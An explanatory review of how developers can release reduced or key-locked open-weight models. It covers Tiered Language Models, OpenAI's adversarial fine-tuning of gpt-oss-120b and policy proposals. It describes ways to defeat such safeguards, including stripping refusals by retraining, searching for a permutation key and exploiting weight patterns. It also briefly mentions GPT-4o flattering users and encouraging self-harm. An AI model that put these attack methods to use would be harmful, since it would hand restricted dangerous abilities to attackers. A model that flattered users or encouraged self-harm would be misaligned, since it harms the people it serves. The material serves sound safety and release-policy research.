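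The first part of this reply fails once the weights are public, because nobody monitors a model on a user's own computer. The second part still applies, but the extra effort may be small for a model that reasons well and can search the scientific literature. GRAM's largest model had 5 billion parameters, and none of its tests included the missing material in the prompt or required a model to reason its way to a dangerous answer.

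## Can all the weights be released with the stronger tier locked by a key?

A developer can publish all of a model's weights and lock a stronger tier with a secret key. El Feghali and colleagues did this with models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, and three simple attacks on the lock failed. But they did not test a determined search for the key and have no proof that one would fail. The lock protects stored facts better than it protects skills, because anyone with suitable training text can teach the public tier a skill without the key.

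They call the design a Tiered Language Model. The published file contains all the weights, unlike a slice or a model with deleted modules, but the weights that hold the restricted ability are in the wrong places.

### A key made of swaps

The key is a list of swaps. Most swaps exchange a neuron in one layer's MLP block with a neuron in another layer's, along with all the weights into and out of both. A few do the same with attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The key for the smaller model has 878 neuron swaps and 2 head swaps. The parameters it moves, about 5% of the total, are called keyed parameters below.

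A toy network has two layers of one neuron each. Each neuron adds its result to a running number, much as transformer blocks do, and the number starts at the input, 2. Neuron A adds three times the amount by which the number exceeds 1. Neuron B subtracts the amount by which the number exceeds 4.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tier (A, then B) | 2 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 5 | 5 − (5 − 4) = 4 |
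| Keyed tier (B, then A) | 2, since 2 does not exceed 4 | 2 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 5 |

The two tiers use the same weights but give different answers. Repeating the swap restores the public tier, so the same key switches the model both ways. The swapped neurons have to come from different layers. Swapping two neurons within a layer doesn't change the model's output, because the layer adds up their results and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

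The idea comes from image recognition. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes training one set of weights to work as two different classifiers, depending on how a secret key shuffles the weights within each layer. The paper calls the hidden classifier a TrojanNet and presents it as a threat, since an industrial spy could smuggle a company's model out inside a harmless one. Sharing the weights lowered accuracy only slightly. A network trained on four sets of images at once, with a different key for each, labelled 93.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

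A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to choose the key before pre-training and train the model to work in both arrangements.

### Training the two tiers

Training has two stages. In the first, both tiers learn to predict the same public text, but they don't have equal control over the weights:

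- the keyed parameters change only to reduce L(keyed)
- all other parameters change to reduce 0.5 × L(public) + 0.5 × L(keyed)

L(public) and L(keyed) are the losses of the two tiers. The public tier runs with the keyed parameters in place, but its loss does not affect their values, so it learns to rely on the other 95% of the parameters. This prepares it for the second stage, when the keyed parameters change again.

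In the second stage, the developer applies the key and fine-tunes the model on private data. Only the keyed parameters change. Since the public tier still contains them, the loss includes a penalty for altering its behaviour:

L = L(private data, with the key) + 0.1 × D(public tier before, public tier now)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the public tier originally gave two next words a probability of 50% each. A shift to 60% and 40% adds 0.02 nats to D, while a shift to 90% and 10% adds 0.51, so the penalty mostly discourages large changes. With a weaker penalty, the keyed tier learned the private data better, but the public tier drifted further.

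With this order of training, both tiers learn everything in the public text, so a developer who wants to lock away dangerous knowledge such as virology must first filter it out of that text and then teach it in the second stage. The keyed parameters then have to hold everything that separates the two tiers.

### What the keyed tier learned

El Feghali and colleagues used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They pre-trained the larger model on 65 billion tokens of English web text, then fine-tuned its keyed tier on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed tier's loss on Spanish fell steadily while its loss on English stayed level. The public tier got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. The results with Portuguese were much the same.

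The keyed tier wrote fluent Spanish but didn't show much knowledge. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of Spain, it wrote that the capital is one of the cities in the province of Madrid. The public tier repeated fragments of the prompt.

They also fine-tuned the larger model to follow instructions. Over 500 steps, the rate at which a language model judge preferred the keyed tier's answers rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public tier's rate fell to about 15%. Both rates start near 50% and add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge was comparing the tiers with each other. If so, the 85% means only that the keyed tier usually beat a weak baseline, a model with no instruction training.

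For the third test, the researchers wrote biographies of 400 fictitious people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and fine-tuned the keyed tier of the smaller model on them. Given three of a person's details, the keyed tier then supplied the fourth correctly every time, while the public tier never did.

A model can also have several locked tiers. The researchers trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the parameters. They taught the first tier German, then the second Turkish and the third Spanish, with extra penalties at each new stage to protect the earlier languages. All three tiers learned their language and kept it, and the public tier's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 nats.

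These tiers are cumulative. A user of the second tier applies the first two keys and gets German and Turkish, and a user of the third gets all three languages. That suits rising clearance levels, but unlike removable modules, the design isn't meant to give someone the third language without the other two.

### What the lock costs

Running both tiers at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pre-training, but the keyed tier can train much less often. When El Feghali and colleagues ran the keyed tier once every 20 steps, it added about 5% to pre-training compute and came close to the loss it reached when trained at every step. The public tier did equally well on both schedules.

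The public tier also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Together the two overheads add about 11% to training (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11). That is a small increase compared with training two models, although the researchers measured both figures only at 180 million parameters.

The key itself is small. A LoRA adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model learned Spanish about as well as the keyed tier did, so the researchers compared the two sizes:

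| Model size | LoRA adapter | Key, in the most compact encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million parameters | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB |

The key sizes are calculated minimums, and the actual files are larger. The saving also matters less than it appears from the ratios, because anyone who can download a 100-billion-parameter model, which takes up nearly 190 GiB at the usual precision, can download another 1.9 GiB.

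### Fine-tuning on half of the secrets

In the main attack, someone without the key obtains half of the 400 biographies and fine-tunes every weight of the public tier on them. If the public tier still contains the other half and hides it only shallowly, this fine-tuning should help recover it. A few worked examples had been enough to unlock password-locked models.

After 100 passes of fine-tuning on the known biographies, the model recited them perfectly but got none of the others right. The same happened with two models that had not seen any of the biographies beforehand, an ordinary model and a Tiered Language Model before its private fine-tuning.

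Like the test that Deeb and Roger designed for unlearning, this one uses independent facts. No two people in the biographies share a profession, a hobby or a salary, so learning that Alice is a doctor who earns $83,472 gives almost no information about Bob's job or salary. The permutation lock passed this test, whereas ordinary unlearning failed a similar one badly.

However, the scoring favours the lock because an answer counted only if the model's single most likely continuation was exactly right. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of Bob's true salary from one in 400,000 to one in 100, the score would still have been zero. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, which can detect partial knowledge. Comparing the probabilities that the three models gave to the correct answers would be a more sensitive check.

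### Facts and skills

The biography test uses independent facts, so it doesn't show how easily someone could relearn a broad skill such as Spanish. Training on half of a collection of Spanish text teaches most of what is in the other half, and an attacker can find plenty of Spanish text on the web without the developer's copy.

The paper's comparisons suggest that relearning would work. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 180-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, and it ended with about the same loss as the keyed tier. They did not try this on the public tier, but in the biography test it memorised new facts as quickly as an ordinary model, so there is little reason to think it would be harder to teach Spanish. Teaching the keyed tier Spanish took eight Nvidia H100 chips about two and a half hours, and an attacker would probably need a similar amount of computing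 time.

So even a perfect lock would only make the public tier as safe as a model that had never learned the restricted subject. For a hospital's patient records or a company's private code, that is strong protection, because outsiders have no other source for the information. For virology, the strength of the protection depends on how much good text is publicly available, as it does after data filtering or deleting a module.

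### Searching for the key

Every weight is in the file and only the arrangement is secret, which is an obvious weak point that fine-tuning does not exploit. El Feghali and colleagues tested how much an attacker would gain from having part of the key. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, from 5% to 100%, and averaged the results of 100 draws at each size. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply.

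The paper compares the key to a cryptographic secret, which overstates its security. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one place produces gibberish, so a guesser can't tell that it is nearly right. Here the facts start to appear before the key is complete. Someone with slightly more than 90% of the swaps could try further ones individually and keep those that raise accuracy. At lower percentages, the model's loss on known biographies might fall before it gets any answer right, which would let someone with far fewer swaps use loss to guide the search, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

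The huge number of possible keys doesn't prove that the lock is secure, either. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. A successful attack on the permutation key would likewise exploit some pattern in the weights.

One such pattern already known is that the keyed neurons tend to have smaller weights than the rest after private fine-tuning. The researchers considered an attacker who knows how many neurons the key moves and picks that many with the smallest weights in each layer. In the model trained on biographies, about 54% of the picks were correct, compared with about 5% for random picks. The pattern was weaker in the three-tier model. It shows which neurons the key moves but not where they belong, and the researchers rightly say that finding where they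 belong is harder.

The attack may be easier than it looks, however, because a neuron's position within a layer makes no difference. If the key swaps two neurons in layer 1 with two in layer 5, either way of pairing them produces the same network. An attacker therefore needs to know only which layer each neuron belongs in, not the exact pairs. The 180-million-parameter model has 12 layers, according to the model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a smaller model from the same group. With 1,756 neurons to place, there are still too many possibilities to try them all. But an attacker could let each suspect neuron run partly in several layers at once, and use ordinary training on known private data to find the mixture that works best. The published tests don't include an attack like this.

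The developer could also accidentally reveal the key's location. Private fine-tuning changes only the keyed parameters, so if the developer publishes the model before and after this stage, anyone can identify those parameters by subtracting one file from the other. The same would happen if the developer later taught the keyed tier something new and published the update under the same key.

### Why a proof would matter

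Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether any rearrangement of a network performs well on a secret task is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The case a developer publishes could still be easy, just as some large numbers are easy to factor although factoring is hard in general. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the key is secure.

Such reasoning went wrong for ArrowCloak, a related scheme that disguises a private model's weights so that an untrusted graphics chip can do most of the calculation. Part of the disguise is a secret permutation. ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the disguise amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten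 their scheme to look like Learning with Errors, but had not shown that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem.

Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak. Across six models, they recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden permutation without querying the protected model. Their attack needed the public model that the private one was fine-tuned from, and it exploited a mask that ArrowCloak applies to all the weights. Tiered Language Models have no such mask, so the attack does not carry over directly. But ArrowCloak had also resisted its designers' attacks, so passing such tests does not show that a scheme is secure.

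El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They offer no cryptographic proof, and they say they have not tested structured searches for the permutation, analysis of the model's activations, or combined attacks. They also warn that larger models may leak in new ways, and the largest model listed on McGill-NLP's model card still has only 650 million parameters. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, discuss a related kind of lock, in which a secret phrase in the prompt unlocks hidden behaviour. They sensibly propose treating every such lock as insecure until rigorous testing shows otherwise. When they re-tested one that guards medical knowledge, it performed well below its published results.

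### Keys compared with withheld adapters

The simplest alternative is to publish an ordinary model and give trusted users a LoRA adapter trained on the restricted data. The adapter learned Spanish about as well as the keyed tier, and it works with a finished model. Its main advantage is that the public file doesn't contain the restricted knowledge, so there is no hidden arrangement to search for.

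El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are larger than keys, that they complicate serving many users from one machine, and that withholding them goes against the spirit of open science and prevents outside research. The second objection has some merit, since a server must load each adapter and do extra calculations for it. But the current permutation lock has to rewrite part of the model to change tiers, which takes about 41 milliseconds for 30 billion parameters, and serving both tiers side by side would need software that nobody has yet described building. The third objection is weaker than it sounds, because researchers without the key have the keyed tier's weights only in the wrong order and can't run it either.

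Encryption answers the objection about size. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts chosen weight matrices with a standard cipher and leaves the rest readable. A developer could publish the model and an encrypted adapter together, then send trusted users only the master key.

| | Permutation key | Withheld adapter | Encrypted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
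| Restricted weights in the public file | Yes, out of order | No | Yes, encrypted |
| What a trusted user receives (180-million-parameter model) | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB | 32 bytes, for a 256-bit key |
| Works with a finished model | No | Yes | Yes |
| What protects the restricted weights | A search problem that few people have studied | Their absence | A cipher that experts have studied for decades |

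Like the permutation key, an encrypted adapter keeps everything in one public release, but its key is much smaller and has far better evidence behind it. The permutation key still has the advantage that its stronger tier adds no parameters, so it could take less compute to run. That seems a small gain for the extra risk when the restricted knowledge is dangerous.

### A leaked key

None of these methods lets a developer revoke access. If someone posts the key, everyone who has downloaded the model can unlock it, including people who downloaded it years earlier. A trusted user could also apply the key and publish the rearranged weights. A key of a few kilobytes fits in an email, so it is easy to distribute and to leak.

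The developer can't just issue a new key either. The weights work only in the arrangements they were trained for, so a new key requires pre-training a new model, and the old model would remain unlocked. A leaked adapter or master key does the same lasting damage, but the developer can train a replacement adapter for future users without repeating the pre-training.

A key protects the stronger tier much better when a company hosts the model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that checks for a key at the start of each prompt and uses it to choose between a restricted adapter and an unrestricted one. In its tests, all 253 prompts with the correct key reached the unrestricted adapter, and none with a wrong, incomplete or missing key did. A stolen key would also work on a hosted model, but only until the company stopped accepting it.

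## What does this mean for releasing reduced versions of open-weight models?

A developer should judge a reduced version of a model by what it can do after a skilled attacker has fine-tuned it, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. How much the attacker recovers depends on how the developer reduced the model. Image-recognition slices trained further at their own size closed less than a quarter of the gap to a larger network, though a user with enough computing power could enlarge a slice. A language model with a subject's modules deleted was about as hard to teach the subject as one never trained on it, but researchers tried only small attacks. A key-locked model withstood three simple attacks, but nobody has published a determined search for its key.

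These results come from small models, so they don't show whether a particular large one is safe to publish. To find that out, the developer has to attack that model before release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers had usually reported how often the released version of an open model refuses harmful requests. Those refusal rates are little evidence of how the model behaves after an attacker retrains it. The paper considers an attacker who has strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

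The attack had two parts. One used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers instead of showing it examples, to make the model comply with harmful requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The other part trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. The biology training had it search the web and find errors that o3, a stronger OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

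The attack had its largest effect on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, and the attacked model scored 71.5%. A developer who had tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

The hacking results barely changed. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach, which the model had already been trained extensively to overcome.

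Wallace and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. They adjusted the usual formula for repeated attempts:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

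OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the attacked model remained below the company's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not say what scores would have counted as High, though the company said it had set thresholds internally in advance.

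The choice of threshold could change the conclusion. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the attacked model scored 75.7%, which falls between the two expert baselines in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The lower baseline, 63%, is the 80th percentile among individual experts. The higher one, 80%, is the score for the answers experts chose most often.

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported attacks of this kind before release. At least one developer has done so since. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a worst-case fine-tuning study of its Inkling models, alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

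### Four scores to compare

For each dangerous ability, the developer of a nested model needs to measure:

- the slice as shipped
- the slice after the strongest fine-tuning the developer can manage
- the full model, with its refusals removed
- the best model already public, ideally after the same fine-tuning

The difference between the fine-tuned slice and the best public model shows how much the release adds to what anyone can already get. The benefit of withholding the remainder is

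full model − the higher of (fine-tuned slice, best public model)

If this is zero or less, withholding the rest of the model keeps no capability from the public, as far as the test can show.

No developer seems to have published all four scores for a nested model, but the next table illustrates the calculation with the gpt-oss results. In it, gpt-oss stands in for the slice, and o3, which OpenAI kept closed, stands in for the full model. They are separate models, so the numbers don't show how well a real slice would recover. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find what went wrong in published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench tests the same skill on procedures that experts wrote down from their own work.

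| Test | gpt-oss as shipped | gpt-oss after the attack | o3 | Best public model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biological-threat questions | 0.0% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% | 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

On the long questions, a public model already scored higher than both gpt-oss and o3, so neither publishing gpt-oss nor withholding o3 changed the best score publicly available. Withholding o3 kept only 1.2 points of performance from the public on tacit knowledge, but much more on practical laboratory problems: 11.0 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. A developer who averaged the four tests would miss this difference.

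The practical tests are also where gpt-oss improved most on what was already public. Wallace and colleagues describe the added risk as minimal, and the scores are well below the expert baselines. But on TroubleshootingBench, which tests a skill that a beginner is likely to lack, the score rose from 18.4% to 25.7%, or about 40% more correct answers.

The comparison somewhat inflates gpt-oss's lead, because the other public models had no extra training or web browsing. The attack raised gpt-oss by 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench. If it raised the best public model by the same amount, that model would reach 21.1%, still 4.6 points behind gpt-oss.

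The best public model can also change while the tests are under way. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and then two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out. They reduced the attacked gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge from 7.0 points to 1.1. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison just before release.

Comparing a release only with public models also lets small increases add up. If every developer may publish a model that scores two points higher than the best public one, ten successive releases can raise the public level by twenty points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. For a nested model, the developer would set a maximum acceptable score for the fine-tuned slice, whatever other companies have published.

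### A slice needs a broader attack

OpenAI designed its attack for a complete model. The attack mostly removed refusals and taught the model to make better use of what it knew and could look up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pre-training, for example on the hazardous documents they had filtered out, might have raised the scores more. For a reduced model, the central question is whether such training can restore what the developer deliberately left out.

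The developer would therefore need to try training the slice on good texts about the withheld subject, adding new parameters to it, and teaching it with answers from the strongest public model. If these attacks are too expensive to run in full, the developer can run them at several smaller budgets and see how quickly the scores rise.

Computing cost may be a weaker barrier than Wallace and colleagues assumed. Their attacker lacks both the expertise and the computing power to train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. OpenAI reports that training that model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If starting from a slice saved 40% of the work, the rough figure from the experiment with mismatched layers, rebuilding a model like this would cost about $2.5 million. That is within the budget they gave the attacker,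 so for a slice of a model this size, the main barrier would be expertise.

Someone with no harmful intentions might also retrain the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open model and publishes the result, a case OpenAI's test did not cover. People with little skill or money could then download the improved version. The developer therefore has to consider the most capable group that might rebuild and share the model, as well as the people who might misuse it.

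Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify an attacker profile before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. The profile has six parts: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results, and easier to compare two developers' tests. Time matters especially for a slice, because an attacker can keep working on a published model for years.

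A description of what the developer left out can't replace these tests. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues still found no clear deficit in biology when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results from filtering, so exactly what a developer removes seems to matter a great deal.

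### Releases are permanent, and leaks can complete them

A developer cannot recall a published slice, so it has to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could do because it hosts the model. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

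Nesting creates an additional risk because, once a slice is public, anyone who obtains the remaining weights can combine the two and run the full model without any training. This applies to every copy of the slice already downloaded.

The public slice helps a thief who can get only a limited amount of data out of the company, or one who gets hold of the remainder after a trusted customer loses its copy. It wouldn't help a thief who could steal the whole model. The smaller the missing part, the easier it is to steal or pass on. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b (61 gibibytes), a remainder with 84% of the parameters would be about 51 gibibytes. A module for one subject could be far smaller, and a permutation key for a small model takes up only a few kilobytes.

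The developer could reduce this risk by training the full model further after publishing the slice, including the weights it shares with the slice, and deleting the old remainder. A remainder stolen later would no longer fit the public slice exactly. But a small mismatch might take little training to repair, and nobody appears to have tested this idea on a nested model.

An attacker can also try to rebuild the withheld part without stealing it. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty depends on the model's size and the share hidden. A developer therefore can't assume that withholding half of a model halves its exposure.

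### How much to publish, and when

Open weights have substantial benefits. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list private use on a person's own computer, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, so it could help clinics that can't afford a hosted model or can't send patient data to one.

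The economic benefits are harder to measure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI itself.

A slice would keep many of these benefits. People could run it privately and adapt it to their own language or trade. But researchers could not audit the withheld part, and users whose legitimate work needs the restricted ability would still depend on the developer.

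Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should decide how open to make a model based on demonstrated safety, not ideology or commercial pressure. They also describe the main obstacle, which is the lack of a common standard. Without one, a company can publish a model after little testing even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. A careful developer may then give up the benefits of openness without preventing much harm.

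Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access in stages, for example through a monitored service, fine-tuning under supervision and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Nested networks suit this approach. The developer could host the smallest slice, let customers fine-tune it under supervision, and publish it if no serious problems appeared. The next slice would then go through the same stages. Hosting first is useful because the developer can still see how people use the slice and can withdraw it.

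A developer could also publish the slice and keep the remainder on a server that completes each calculation. Casper and colleagues discuss such split deployments as a possible step before full release. The developer can still refuse requests for the stronger tier, but a language model would need to contact the server for every token, which slows it down. Attackers might also use the server's answers to train a replacement for the remainder.

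Toh and Jain would never make the most capable systems downloadable. They propose open weights for educational models, registration for more capable research models, and hosted or otherwise controlled access for frontier systems. An independent body would assign each system to one of these three tiers based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. If these criteria indicated different tiers, the highest would apply.

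They also object that developers lose control of a model after release, and that tests of the original model are little evidence of how modified versions will behave. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200. The objection about testing is strong if the developer tested the model only as released. It is weaker if the developer also tested the dangerous versions an attacker could make, although no set of tests can cover them all.

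The scheme's rule for choosing the highest tier could also restrict some fairly harmless systems. A model offered for operational use in aviation or finance would go into the top tier even if it had little general ability. The scheme also classifies each system separately, so a slice could qualify for open release on its own scores. An assessor would need to look at the full model too, because the public would have all of it if the rest leaked.

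As Toh and Jain note, the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found in a 2024 report that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

### Trusted access today

Companies already give trusted users more capability, but they do it by granting an account access to a different model. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defence works this way.

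Anthropic applied a similar restriction to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Zhang says Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of these cybersecurity concerns and restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

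If these companies replaced their separate models with nested networks, they would still have to decide whom to trust and keep monitoring approved users.

Publishing the lowest tier would be a much bigger change. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently close the account of someone who misuses even their ordinary models, but that person could keep using a tier that had been published. The lowest tier therefore needs a stricter limit if the developer publishes it than if they host it.

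### How long withholding helps

Withholding the remainder protects an ability only until someone publishes a model with it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Zhang cites a later estimate of six months to a year. If a leading developer published a slice today, these estimates suggest open models might match its full model within about a year, even if nobody rebuilt the remainder.

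The gap can be much wider in a particular subject. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Two open models from China, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 32.2% and 24.4%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with these attacks.

Suppose a developer's full model scores 76% on this test and its slice reaches 50% after fine-tuning. Publishing the slice would raise the best public score by about 18 points, even if the slice were no better than existing open models at everything else. Withholding the rest of the model would still keep the best public score 26 points below the full model's. The developer might publish a slice with weaker hacking ability, or delay the release while defenders use the full model to find and fix flaws.

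Once an open model matches the full model in every dangerous subject, publishing the withheld part adds little that an attacker couldn't already download. The developer could then attack the full model in the same way, check the results against its own absolute limit, and reconsider releasing the withheld part.
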